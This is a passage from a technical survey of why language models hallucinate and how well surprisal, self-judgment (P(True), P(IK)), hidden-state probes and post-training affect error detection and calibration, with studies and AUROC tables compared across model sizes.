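where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, 364 for a birthday. With 20% singletons, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the guarantee is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model makes errors at a rate of about $\text{sr}$ or less, so calibration alone does not force a much higher rate.

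The bound assumes that the training text has no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the right answers are random, independent of one another and equally likely. Birthdays roughly fit these assumptions, but birthplaces are not equally likely, so a model with no training data on a player can guess "São Paulo" and be right 35% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a program that can check answers against the document can discard any that contradict it. The argument therefore explains recall errors but not derivable inconsistencies, which must have other causes. It does not explain every recall error either. Publications usually appear many times in training text, so few should be singletons, but models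 are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles.

### Tests and objections

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound on simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose as well.

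They then made models less calibrated on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations, which included fine-tuned language models. This is good evidence that making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination in small, controlled settings. *PNAS* published the study in 2026 and lists Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, as its reviewers, so the test is not entirely independent.

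Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They find that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, hallucination depends on innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates hallucinates with high probability, while one that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because the framework assumes that all training statements are true. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from saying new things. They also show that more training data cannot by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds had left that possibility open because it becomes uninformative for very large collections of text.

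These results depend on the strong assumption that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. But a model can have good grounds for a statement it has never seen, as when it correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a setting where the examples narrow down which unseen strings are valid. They showed that an algorithm that sees only valid strings of an unknown language can eventually generate new ones without error. Kalai and colleagues reply that such work also reveals a trade-off, since a generator that avoids all errors may fail to produce the full range of valid text.

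A model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is uncertain, which is why Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable. Suppose a model says "I don't know" for every obscure player, and answers for famous ones with a probability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%. The ECE of its answers is zero and it rarely hallucinates. By the theorem's definition it is badly miscalibrated, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. A model's stated answers can therefore be calibrated to truth without the hallucinations that calibration to text makes unavoidable.

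### What post-training changes

Post-training can therefore damage calibration by replacing guesses with abstentions, which is desirable, or by making the guesses more confident, which is not. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early sign of a change in calibration. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

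Simple arithmetic shows how reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and its only rival 40%, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the preferred answer with probability $q$, the average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The answer would then have zero surprisal and still be wrong 40% of the time, whereas the pretraining objective would have kept $q$ at 0.6. Developers often penalize large departures from the original model, which limits this effect.

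Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The imitation-trained version, which used the same kind of loss as pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Across their other tests, instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. This agrees with *HACK*'s earlier finding that a tuned Mistral gave much higher probabilities to its errors than the base version did.

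A model can become overconfident and still rank its answers equally well. If tuning raises its confidence in every answer but keeps their order, the AUROC stays the same. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were right.

### When the answer follows a chain of reasoning

Surprisal becomes harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

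$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r)$$

The surprisal of the final answer tokens measures only how likely the answer is given the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled chains end in "42" and 20 end in other numbers, and the model assigns each answer a probability of 99% given the chain before it. Every final answer then has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, even though the model's probability of answering "42" across all chains is only about 0.6.

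Nakkiran and colleagues measured this wider kind of confidence, not the surprisal of the final tokens. Writing out their reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of its samples. Their theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model usually can't predict its own answer before working through the problem. To test this, they trained small add-on modules for Qwen 2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions could be predicted well were also better calibrated.

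Larger reasoning models also show evidence of overconfidence, though in their decisions about when to answer and not in their probabilities. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in the prompt how much credit a model would earn by abstaining. When abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, all four would have scored higher by never answering, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

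### Temperature scaling

Developers can often repair calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature. They choose $T$ using questions with known answers, usually by minimizing the average surprisal of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on two-option questions but is right only 75% of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1 but should be 3 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, which lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75 and the ECE on these questions from 0.15 to zero.

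Temperature scaling does not improve the ranking. With two options, it keeps the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. This is true of any correction that preserves the order. For the 100 footballers, the model gives the same distribution every time. Those distributions remain identical to one another at any temperature, so they still cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

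When some questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by probability. At $T = 2$, an answer with probability 0.55 against a single rival falls to 0.53, but an answer with probability 0.60 against eight rivals at 0.05 each falls to 0.30. This reordering may raise or lower the AUROC, but it only weighs the same logits differently and adds no evidence about which answer is true.

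A single temperature may also not suit every task. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models that reasoned in writing were mostly underconfident on school mathematics problems and overconfident on competition problems. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, and correcting overconfidence requires one above 1, so a single temperature will leave the models miscalibrated on at least one of the two sets.

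## Can a model judge its own answer better than its surprisal does?

Surprisal measures how improbable an answer's tokens were as the model generated them. A developer can also have the same model assess the finished answer. The simplest way is to ask the model whether the answer is true and read off the probability it assigns to "true". The developer can also train the model to predict whether it will get a question right, or train a probe to recognize errors from the model's hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Apart from labelled examples in training, these methods use only the parameters and context that surprisal already depends on, so any advantage has to come from using them better.

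### What a second look can add

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking "89 and 97" takes one multiplication. A check can also carry out a derivation that the model skipped the first time. Suppose that, according to a notice, a museum opens at ten o'clock and stays open for eight hours. A model that wrote "five" as the closing time because many museums close at five may add eight hours to ten o'clock when someone asks whether "five" agrees with the notice. For derivable answers, the context contains all the information needed to check them.

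A model has to check a recalled answer against the same memory that produced it. If it has stored nothing about an obscure Brazilian footballer, the best it can do when asked whether he was born in São Paulo is to assign "yes" a probability of 0.35. It would assign the same probability for every such player, so the AUROC among them is 0.5, as it was for surprisal.

Checking can still help with recall in some cases. Asking the model whether an answer is true avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings, because the question is about the answer's meaning. In the Darwin example, the most likely wording had a probability of only 0.4, but the model could still give a probability of 0.9 that the answer is true. A model may also recall a fact in only one direction. It may fail to name the famous child of a little-known parent, yet name the parent when asked about the child.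 A check that starts from the proposed answer can then find a mistake that the model could not avoid when answering the original question.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first samples an answer. A new prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). The researchers tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and Lambada, a set of story passages, each with a missing word.

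When the prompt contained no solved examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With those examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap was larger for larger models.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgments further on short answers, but less on programs and written-out mathematics. Part of this gain may come from agreement among the samples, since they are all in the prompt. If so, that part of the gain won't extend to errors that the model repeats in every sample.

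Answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the boundary between answers it would accept and answers it would reject. The same selection effect makes surprisal look better at detecting errors supplied to a model than errors the model generated itself.

Later comparisons were less encouraging. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared P(True) with logits and probes on two small instruction-tuned models. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA, on Winobias (where the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to) and on a set of mathematics problems. The first two rows use only the tokens of the exact answer.

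| Method | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On trivia, P(True) was about as good as the lowest logit with Mistral and somewhat worse with Llama. On mathematics it was clearly worse with both, even though checking should have had its greatest advantage there because the answers can be derived. This is probably because P(True), like surprisal, comes from a single forward pass, which may not be enough to check a problem with several steps.

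The comparison is limited because it used logits, which are not the same as surprisal, as the results on spilled energy showed, and because its two models are small and old. But it does show that asking a model about its answer does not always work better than using the logits it produced while answering.

### Predicting whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share. (They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but early experiments showed no major gain.)

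P(IK) scores a question rather than any particular answer. A developer can use it to judge whether a model probably knows where a famous player was born, but if the model gives different birthplaces in two samples, both get the same score.

The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated questions the model mostly answered correctly from the rest. One version was trained only on TriviaQA and the other on the first four tasks in the table, so neither was trained on the word problems of GSM8K.

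| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lambada | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the ability carried over from trivia to other tasks, but calibration did not. On Lambada, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly every question.

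P(IK) also responded to evidence in the context, although the training questions came without any. The model gave a probability of 18% that it could say which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK), wrong hints raised it less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

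A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on questions that only one of them had answered correctly. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only model B got right. Model B's averaged 0.48 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on model A's. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the differences of five and seven percentage points are small, so it could mostly measure general difficulty.

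### Many right answers or missing knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues found that varied answers don't always mean a model is ignorant. On programming tasks, the entropy of the answers became a worse guide to success as models grew, because larger models solved more problems and also found a greater variety of correct solutions. Surprisal has the same weakness, as the question about jurors showed.

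*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) proposed a way to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because several continuations are valid. It used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are uncertain, the text could probably continue in many ways. Simple probes on the small model's hidden states could predict which of the two applied, including on kinds of text the probes were not trained on.

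This suggests that a model's hidden states distinguish two sources of uncertainty that its surprisal does not. But a large model's confidence is an imperfect substitute for truth, because the model may be confident in a common misconception. A small model may also be confidently wrong, and a method that starts from its uncertain tokens will miss those errors.

### Are models better at judging their reasoning than their memory?

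*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, tested whether models act on their confidence. In its "Delegate Game", a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the team's right answers. The prompt first shows the teammate's record on similar questions. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should score higher than when it answers everything itself.

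Of 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3, eight improved significantly on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning. Only two improved on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that need a short written answer. This seems to support the idea that judging a derivation is easier than judging a recalled fact.

But the two sets also differ in format, so the report swapped the formats. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and the models did considerably worse on the reasoning questions without them. Part of the original gap came from where each model set its threshold for delegating. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, delegated too many of the factual questions, while GPT-4o delegated too few. Some models also lost points because they changed their earlier answers during the game.

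The report then correlated whether the model chose to answer with whether it had answered the same question correctly outside the game. This measure depends less on the threshold. The differences between factual and reasoning questions became smaller, and most models scored above zero on every set. The highest score was 0.32. A model that knows half of 100 questions and delegates half of them would get that score by making the right choice on 66, where guessing would give 50. Some of the correlation may come from surface features such as question length.

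The evidence therefore doesn't show that models judge reasoning better than recall. It is also an imperfect test of the difference between derivable and recalled answers, because GPQA questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and the models chose before answering, so they had no finished derivation to check.

### What a check after the answer finds

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) tests ways of checking finished answers. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding, getting 75.5% right, and stated its confidence in each answer. A new prompt then showed the model its answer, and the model judged whether that answer was correct before giving a final one.

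Stated confidence, often called verbal confidence, was no better than surprisal at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the log-probability of the answer tokens. However, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.20.

In its yes-or-no judgments, Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Used as a two-valued error score, the judgment has an AUROC of (0.98 + 0.32)/2 = 0.65, which is lower than the log-probability's. But at these rates, roughly five out of six rejected answers were wrong.

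Among wrong answers, log-probability predicted Gemma's judgment no better than guessing (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence predicted it better (0.74). Gemma therefore rejected errors with low surprisal about as often as errors with high surprisal, so combining its judgment with surprisal should catch some errors that surprisal alone would miss.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this with a distinction from neuroscience. In a "first-order" account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a "second-order" account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer afterwards and can disagree with the choice. Even in a purely first-order system, a probability of only 0.35 for the chosen answer is good reason to suspect an error. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a system could never detect its own errors because a greedy answer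 always has the highest probability. But a first-order system could not rate another answer above the one it chose, and Gemma sometimes did. Its final answers were 79.2% correct, up from 75.5%, and greedy decoding rules out a lucky new sample as the cause.

Gemma seems to start evaluating the answer before it receives any request to check it. Probes trained on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer predicted the later judgment with an AUROC of 0.99, even though Gemma computes this state before it reads the instruction that follows. A further experiment tested whether the state affects the judgment. Erasing the information about the answer from the prompt almost eliminated error detection, and restoring the original state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of it. Erasing only that state had no effect, so other positions must hold the same information.

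These high AUROCs measure how well a probe predicts the model's judgment of its answer, not whether the answer is true. If Gemma labels a false answer as true, a probe that predicts this label is counted as correct, even though the error remains undetected.

The same probe weakly predicted which errors Gemma could repair, with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its judgment predicted when. When an error can be repaired, the hidden state may reflect knowledge that the model failed to retrieve on its first attempt.

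Gemma also judged errors supplied to it more accurately than its own. The researchers measured accuracy with $d'$, which is zero for guessing and rises as the judgments better separate right answers from wrong ones. $d'$ was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 when the false answers were plausible ones from elsewhere, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question.

### Errors that a model could withdraw

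A model may not check its answer even if it can recall the facts needed to do so. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction, defined as a model acknowledging an error immediately and without being asked. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago in a separate conversation. The test sets include a wrong answer only if the model contradicts it when asked a separate question of this kind. They also include correct answers for comparison.

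Each answer was placed in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the kind of question. Of the answers they withdrew, 77% to 99% were wrong.

To find out why withdrawals were so rare, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to other factual questions. They call the probe's score the model's belief in its answer. On the new test sets, the score predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but much better whether the model would withdraw it. So for most of the errors the model didn't withdraw, its hidden state while writing the answer resembled that of a model giving a right answer, even though a different question would have brought out the contradicting fact.

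The researchers also steered the hidden state, as in *HACK*, but at the last answer token and in both directions. Moving the state towards "wrong" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all answers, and moving it towards "right" reduced withdrawals to almost none. But steering did not make the models better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. In one version of the test, Llama withdrew 97% of its wrong answers, but half of all the answers it withdrew were correct.

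Llama often ended its reply right after the name. When the researchers added the word "is", which forced it to continue the sentence, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions, up from 26%. Precision, the share of withdrawn answers that were wrong, fell only from 90% to 83%. The longer sentence may have led the model to write down the birthplace, which would turn a recall error into a contradiction in the context. The added word did not help on questions about the children of particular parents.

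Training worked better. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to state whether each answer was correct, it withdrew 85% of its wrong answers in one test set and 90% in the other. Of the answers it withdrew, 78% and 90% respectively were wrong. The original probe's score also matched correctness more closely after the fine-tuning. These figures are for the same kinds of question as in training and for errors that the model already had the knowledge to catch, so they don't show that training would help with a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthplace.

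### What probes add

Probes look for signs of error in the model's hidden states instead of relying on the model's own judgment. They did best in the comparison by Orgad and colleagues, but researchers have disagreed about what the probes detect.

An early view was that a model may represent the truth internally and still say something false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions with two possible answers. With GPT-J, a linear probe was right more often than choosing the more probable answer: 62.5% versus 61.8% on yes-or-no questions, 88.6% versus 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% versus 50.4% on true-or-false statements.

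They found that the probe and the output rarely disagreed when both were confident, except on the true-or-false statements. Most disagreements arose when at least one of them was uncertain, and the probe's probabilities were much better calibrated. They therefore attribute much of the probe's success to calibration. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because only moving the model's two probabilities closer to 0.5 would never change which answer was more probable. The probe must also have ranked the answers differently on some of the uncertain questions.

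The probe also benefited from training on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the statements, but less accurate by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions. Much of a probe's lead over surprisal may therefore come from its training on the task. Combining the probe with the output was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of six cases, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

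Orgad and colleagues found that probes, like token scores, work better on the answer tokens than elsewhere in the reply. On TriviaQA with Mistral, a probe at the last answer token had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Much of the signal therefore reflects whether the model can answer the question at all, as with P(IK), and the rest depends on the answer it gave.

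The probes did not transfer well between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they rarely exceeded that of the lowest logit, which requires no training. Even these scores overstate the probes' performance, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that the signal might be reversed on a new task. A developer without labels would not know when to reverse it. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall.

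Hidden states are also less predictive of repeated errors than of scattered ones. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict how a model would behave over 30 samples of its answer to a question. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

The largest advantage over surprisal appears in long texts. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations while a model writes (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 labelled these entities in the training texts using web search. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while a LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity is computed for single tokens, and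 each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

| Method | LongFact (long factual texts) | HealthBench (medical texts) | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities in LongFact, perplexity detects 30% of the invented ones and the LoRA probe detects 72%. In a long text, there are many places where any of several names would be correct, so a correct name can have high surprisal. A probe can learn to ignore this kind of uncertainty. The probe's advantage is less reliable on short answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe had 0.92.

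These probes transferred better than those of Orgad and colleagues. They worked on both HealthBench and MATH, although neither was in the training data. More varied training texts probably helped, since probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long ones.

Labelling errors limit the precision of these measurements. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probes also target invented entities, so they may miss a false statement that connects two real entities.

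In a further experiment, Obeso and colleagues tested each model's probe on texts written by the other models. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own texts, which casts doubt on the idea that such probes detect a model's private knowledge of its own errors. When another model wrote the text, the probe can detect that the writer was guessing only from the text itself. The probe may rely on its own model's knowledge, or on the fact that models invent some kinds of detail, such as exact citations, more often than others. In the second case, the probe has learned a prior over errors, and it could still miss an invented citation that looks like a typical real one.

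## How do these signals change as models grow?

Larger models store more facts, so they make fewer recall errors, but their surprisal is not necessarily a better guide to the errors that remain. They may use their context better, which should raise the surprisal of answers that contradict it. But they may also assign lower surprisal to the errors they still make. Instruction tuning and written reasoning can also affect both accuracy and surprisal, so comparing a small model with a large one isolates the effect of size only if their training was otherwise the same.

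### More stored facts

The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references combines model size and topic frequency. With the number of parameters $P$ in billions, the fitted values are $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. Having ten times as many parameters therefore helps recall as much as having about 1,650 times as many published works on the topic. The table lists the formula's predicted quality scores.

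| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Larger models also recall less familiar material. The median correctly recalled reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Rare topics remain difficult even for the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters). It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

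Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the school topic would require a model with about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far above the 1 to 405 billion parameters of the models used for the fit. Models of equal size but different training also differed by up to 0.23 in quality, so size is not the only factor. One of the researchers co-founded the service that graded the references, but the other four checked its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

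Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a Gemma 3 model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it had encoded but could not recall grew, reaching 40% without written reasoning. More of a larger model's errors therefore concern facts it has stored. This doesn't mean that recall got worse, because a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, and the smallest model had encoded at most 15% of the facts.

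### Use of the context

*Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models and found that when the prompt contained a false statement, larger models more often answered from memory instead of following the prompt. The rank correlation between model size and the share of answers from memory was 0.53 over all six kinds of fact.

Part of this is because larger models have stored more facts, and a model can answer from memory only if it has stored the fact. Without the false statement, accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models. The correlation with size was also strongest (0.77 to 0.81) for authors, founders, headquarters and athletes' sports, and weaker for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which even fairly small models have stored.

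Larger models also show signs of using the context better. In the earlier test, for example, Pythia 12B responded much more strongly to negation than Pythia 1B did. But all of these prompts state the false answer word for word, so they don't show whether larger models are better at deriving an unstated answer, such as the museum's closing time.

A stronger memory can make surprisal less useful for detecting contradictions with the context. In the earlier example of Google's founding, a larger model may assign low surprisal to the true year even though it contradicts the text. However, models don't always favor what they memorized over the context. All 31 models followed the context more often when a passage of about 120 tokens elaborated the false claim than they did after a single sentence, and the median increase was 19 percentage points.

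The effect of post-training varied between model families. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it made Qwen3 models choose the remembered answer 13 percentage points less often. The instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models chose it 21 points more often than their base versions, while the versions trained for reasoning chose it 5 points less often. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one could therefore show a difference in either direction that is due to post-training rather than size.

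### Fewer errors, but harder ones

The AUROC depends on both the kinds of errors a model makes and how well the score detects each kind. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong. Its wrong answer varies between samples on 450 of these questions and stays the same on the other 150. A larger model corrects 350 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 75%.

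Now suppose that a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on varying errors and 0.56 on repeated ones, which are the averages that Tan and colleagues found for answer probability. If the scores of right answers keep the same distribution, the overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of errors of each kind:

$$\text{small: } \frac{450 \times 0.75 + 150 \times 0.56}{600} \approx 0.70, \qquad \text{large: } \frac{100 \times 0.75 + 150 \times 0.56}{250} \approx 0.64$$

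The detector works exactly as well as before on each kind of error, and the larger model makes 350 fewer errors. The AUROC falls only because most of the errors that were easy to detect are gone.

Tan and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, which recur in all 15 further samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. These may not be the same errors at each size, since a larger model may correct some that a smaller one repeats and start repeating others that used to vary. The comparison included no base models, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone.

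Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B also give no sign that answer probability gets steadily worse at finding either kind of error as models grow. From 7B to 14B, its AUROC rose for both kinds on SciQ and fell for both on TriviaQA.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and AUROC on 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models. The AUROC is computed from the probability of the generated tokens, and the last two columns are shares of each model's errors.

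| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Right answer available | Available, but first token wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 0.759 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.0% | 0.744 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24.6% | 0.832 | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 0.806 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 0.705 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 0.735 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% | 0.776 | 28% | 7.6% |
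| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 0.740 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 0.719 | 47% | 10.2% |

In both families, the largest model has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters have a higher AUROC than smaller ones, so the decline isn't steady. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the drop in the largest models, because the AUROC of the Llama base models also fell, from 0.812 at 8 billion parameters to 0.745 at 70 billion. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because the 72-billion-parameter model belongs to an older generation than the others.

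### Errors with the right answer available

To measure whether the right answer was available, Yeom and colleagues listed the tokens that can begin any wording the benchmark accepts, usually 5 to 20 wordings per question. They then added up the probabilities the model gave those tokens at the start of its answer. If the total was at least 0.2 and the answer was still wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

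In one example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model's probability for that answer was split across three first tokens, "Saint" (0.244), "St" (0.115) and "C" (0.131). Together they were more probable than "Mos" (0.312), the beginning of a wrong answer, but greedy decoding chose "Mos" because it was the most probable single token.

The share of errors where the right answer was available rose from 16% in the smallest tuned models to 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. From the smallest to the largest Llama, these errors rose from 401 to 780, while other errors fell from 2,158 to 879. This fits the finding that larger models' errors more often concern facts they have stored.

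But Yeom and colleagues' title overstates the case by saying that the models misfire "despite knowing the answer". When Qwen3.5 9B got the first token wrong, the right answer had an average probability of about 0.26 and the wrong token 0.44. A calibrated model that gives two candidates similar probabilities will often make such errors, and its second choice will sometimes be right. A plausible guess can have a probability of 0.2 without any memory of the fact, as "São Paulo" did for the obscure footballers.

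The measure also uses only the first token. If the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if the model gave "Smith" almost no probability. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token fits the right answer but the continuation doesn't.

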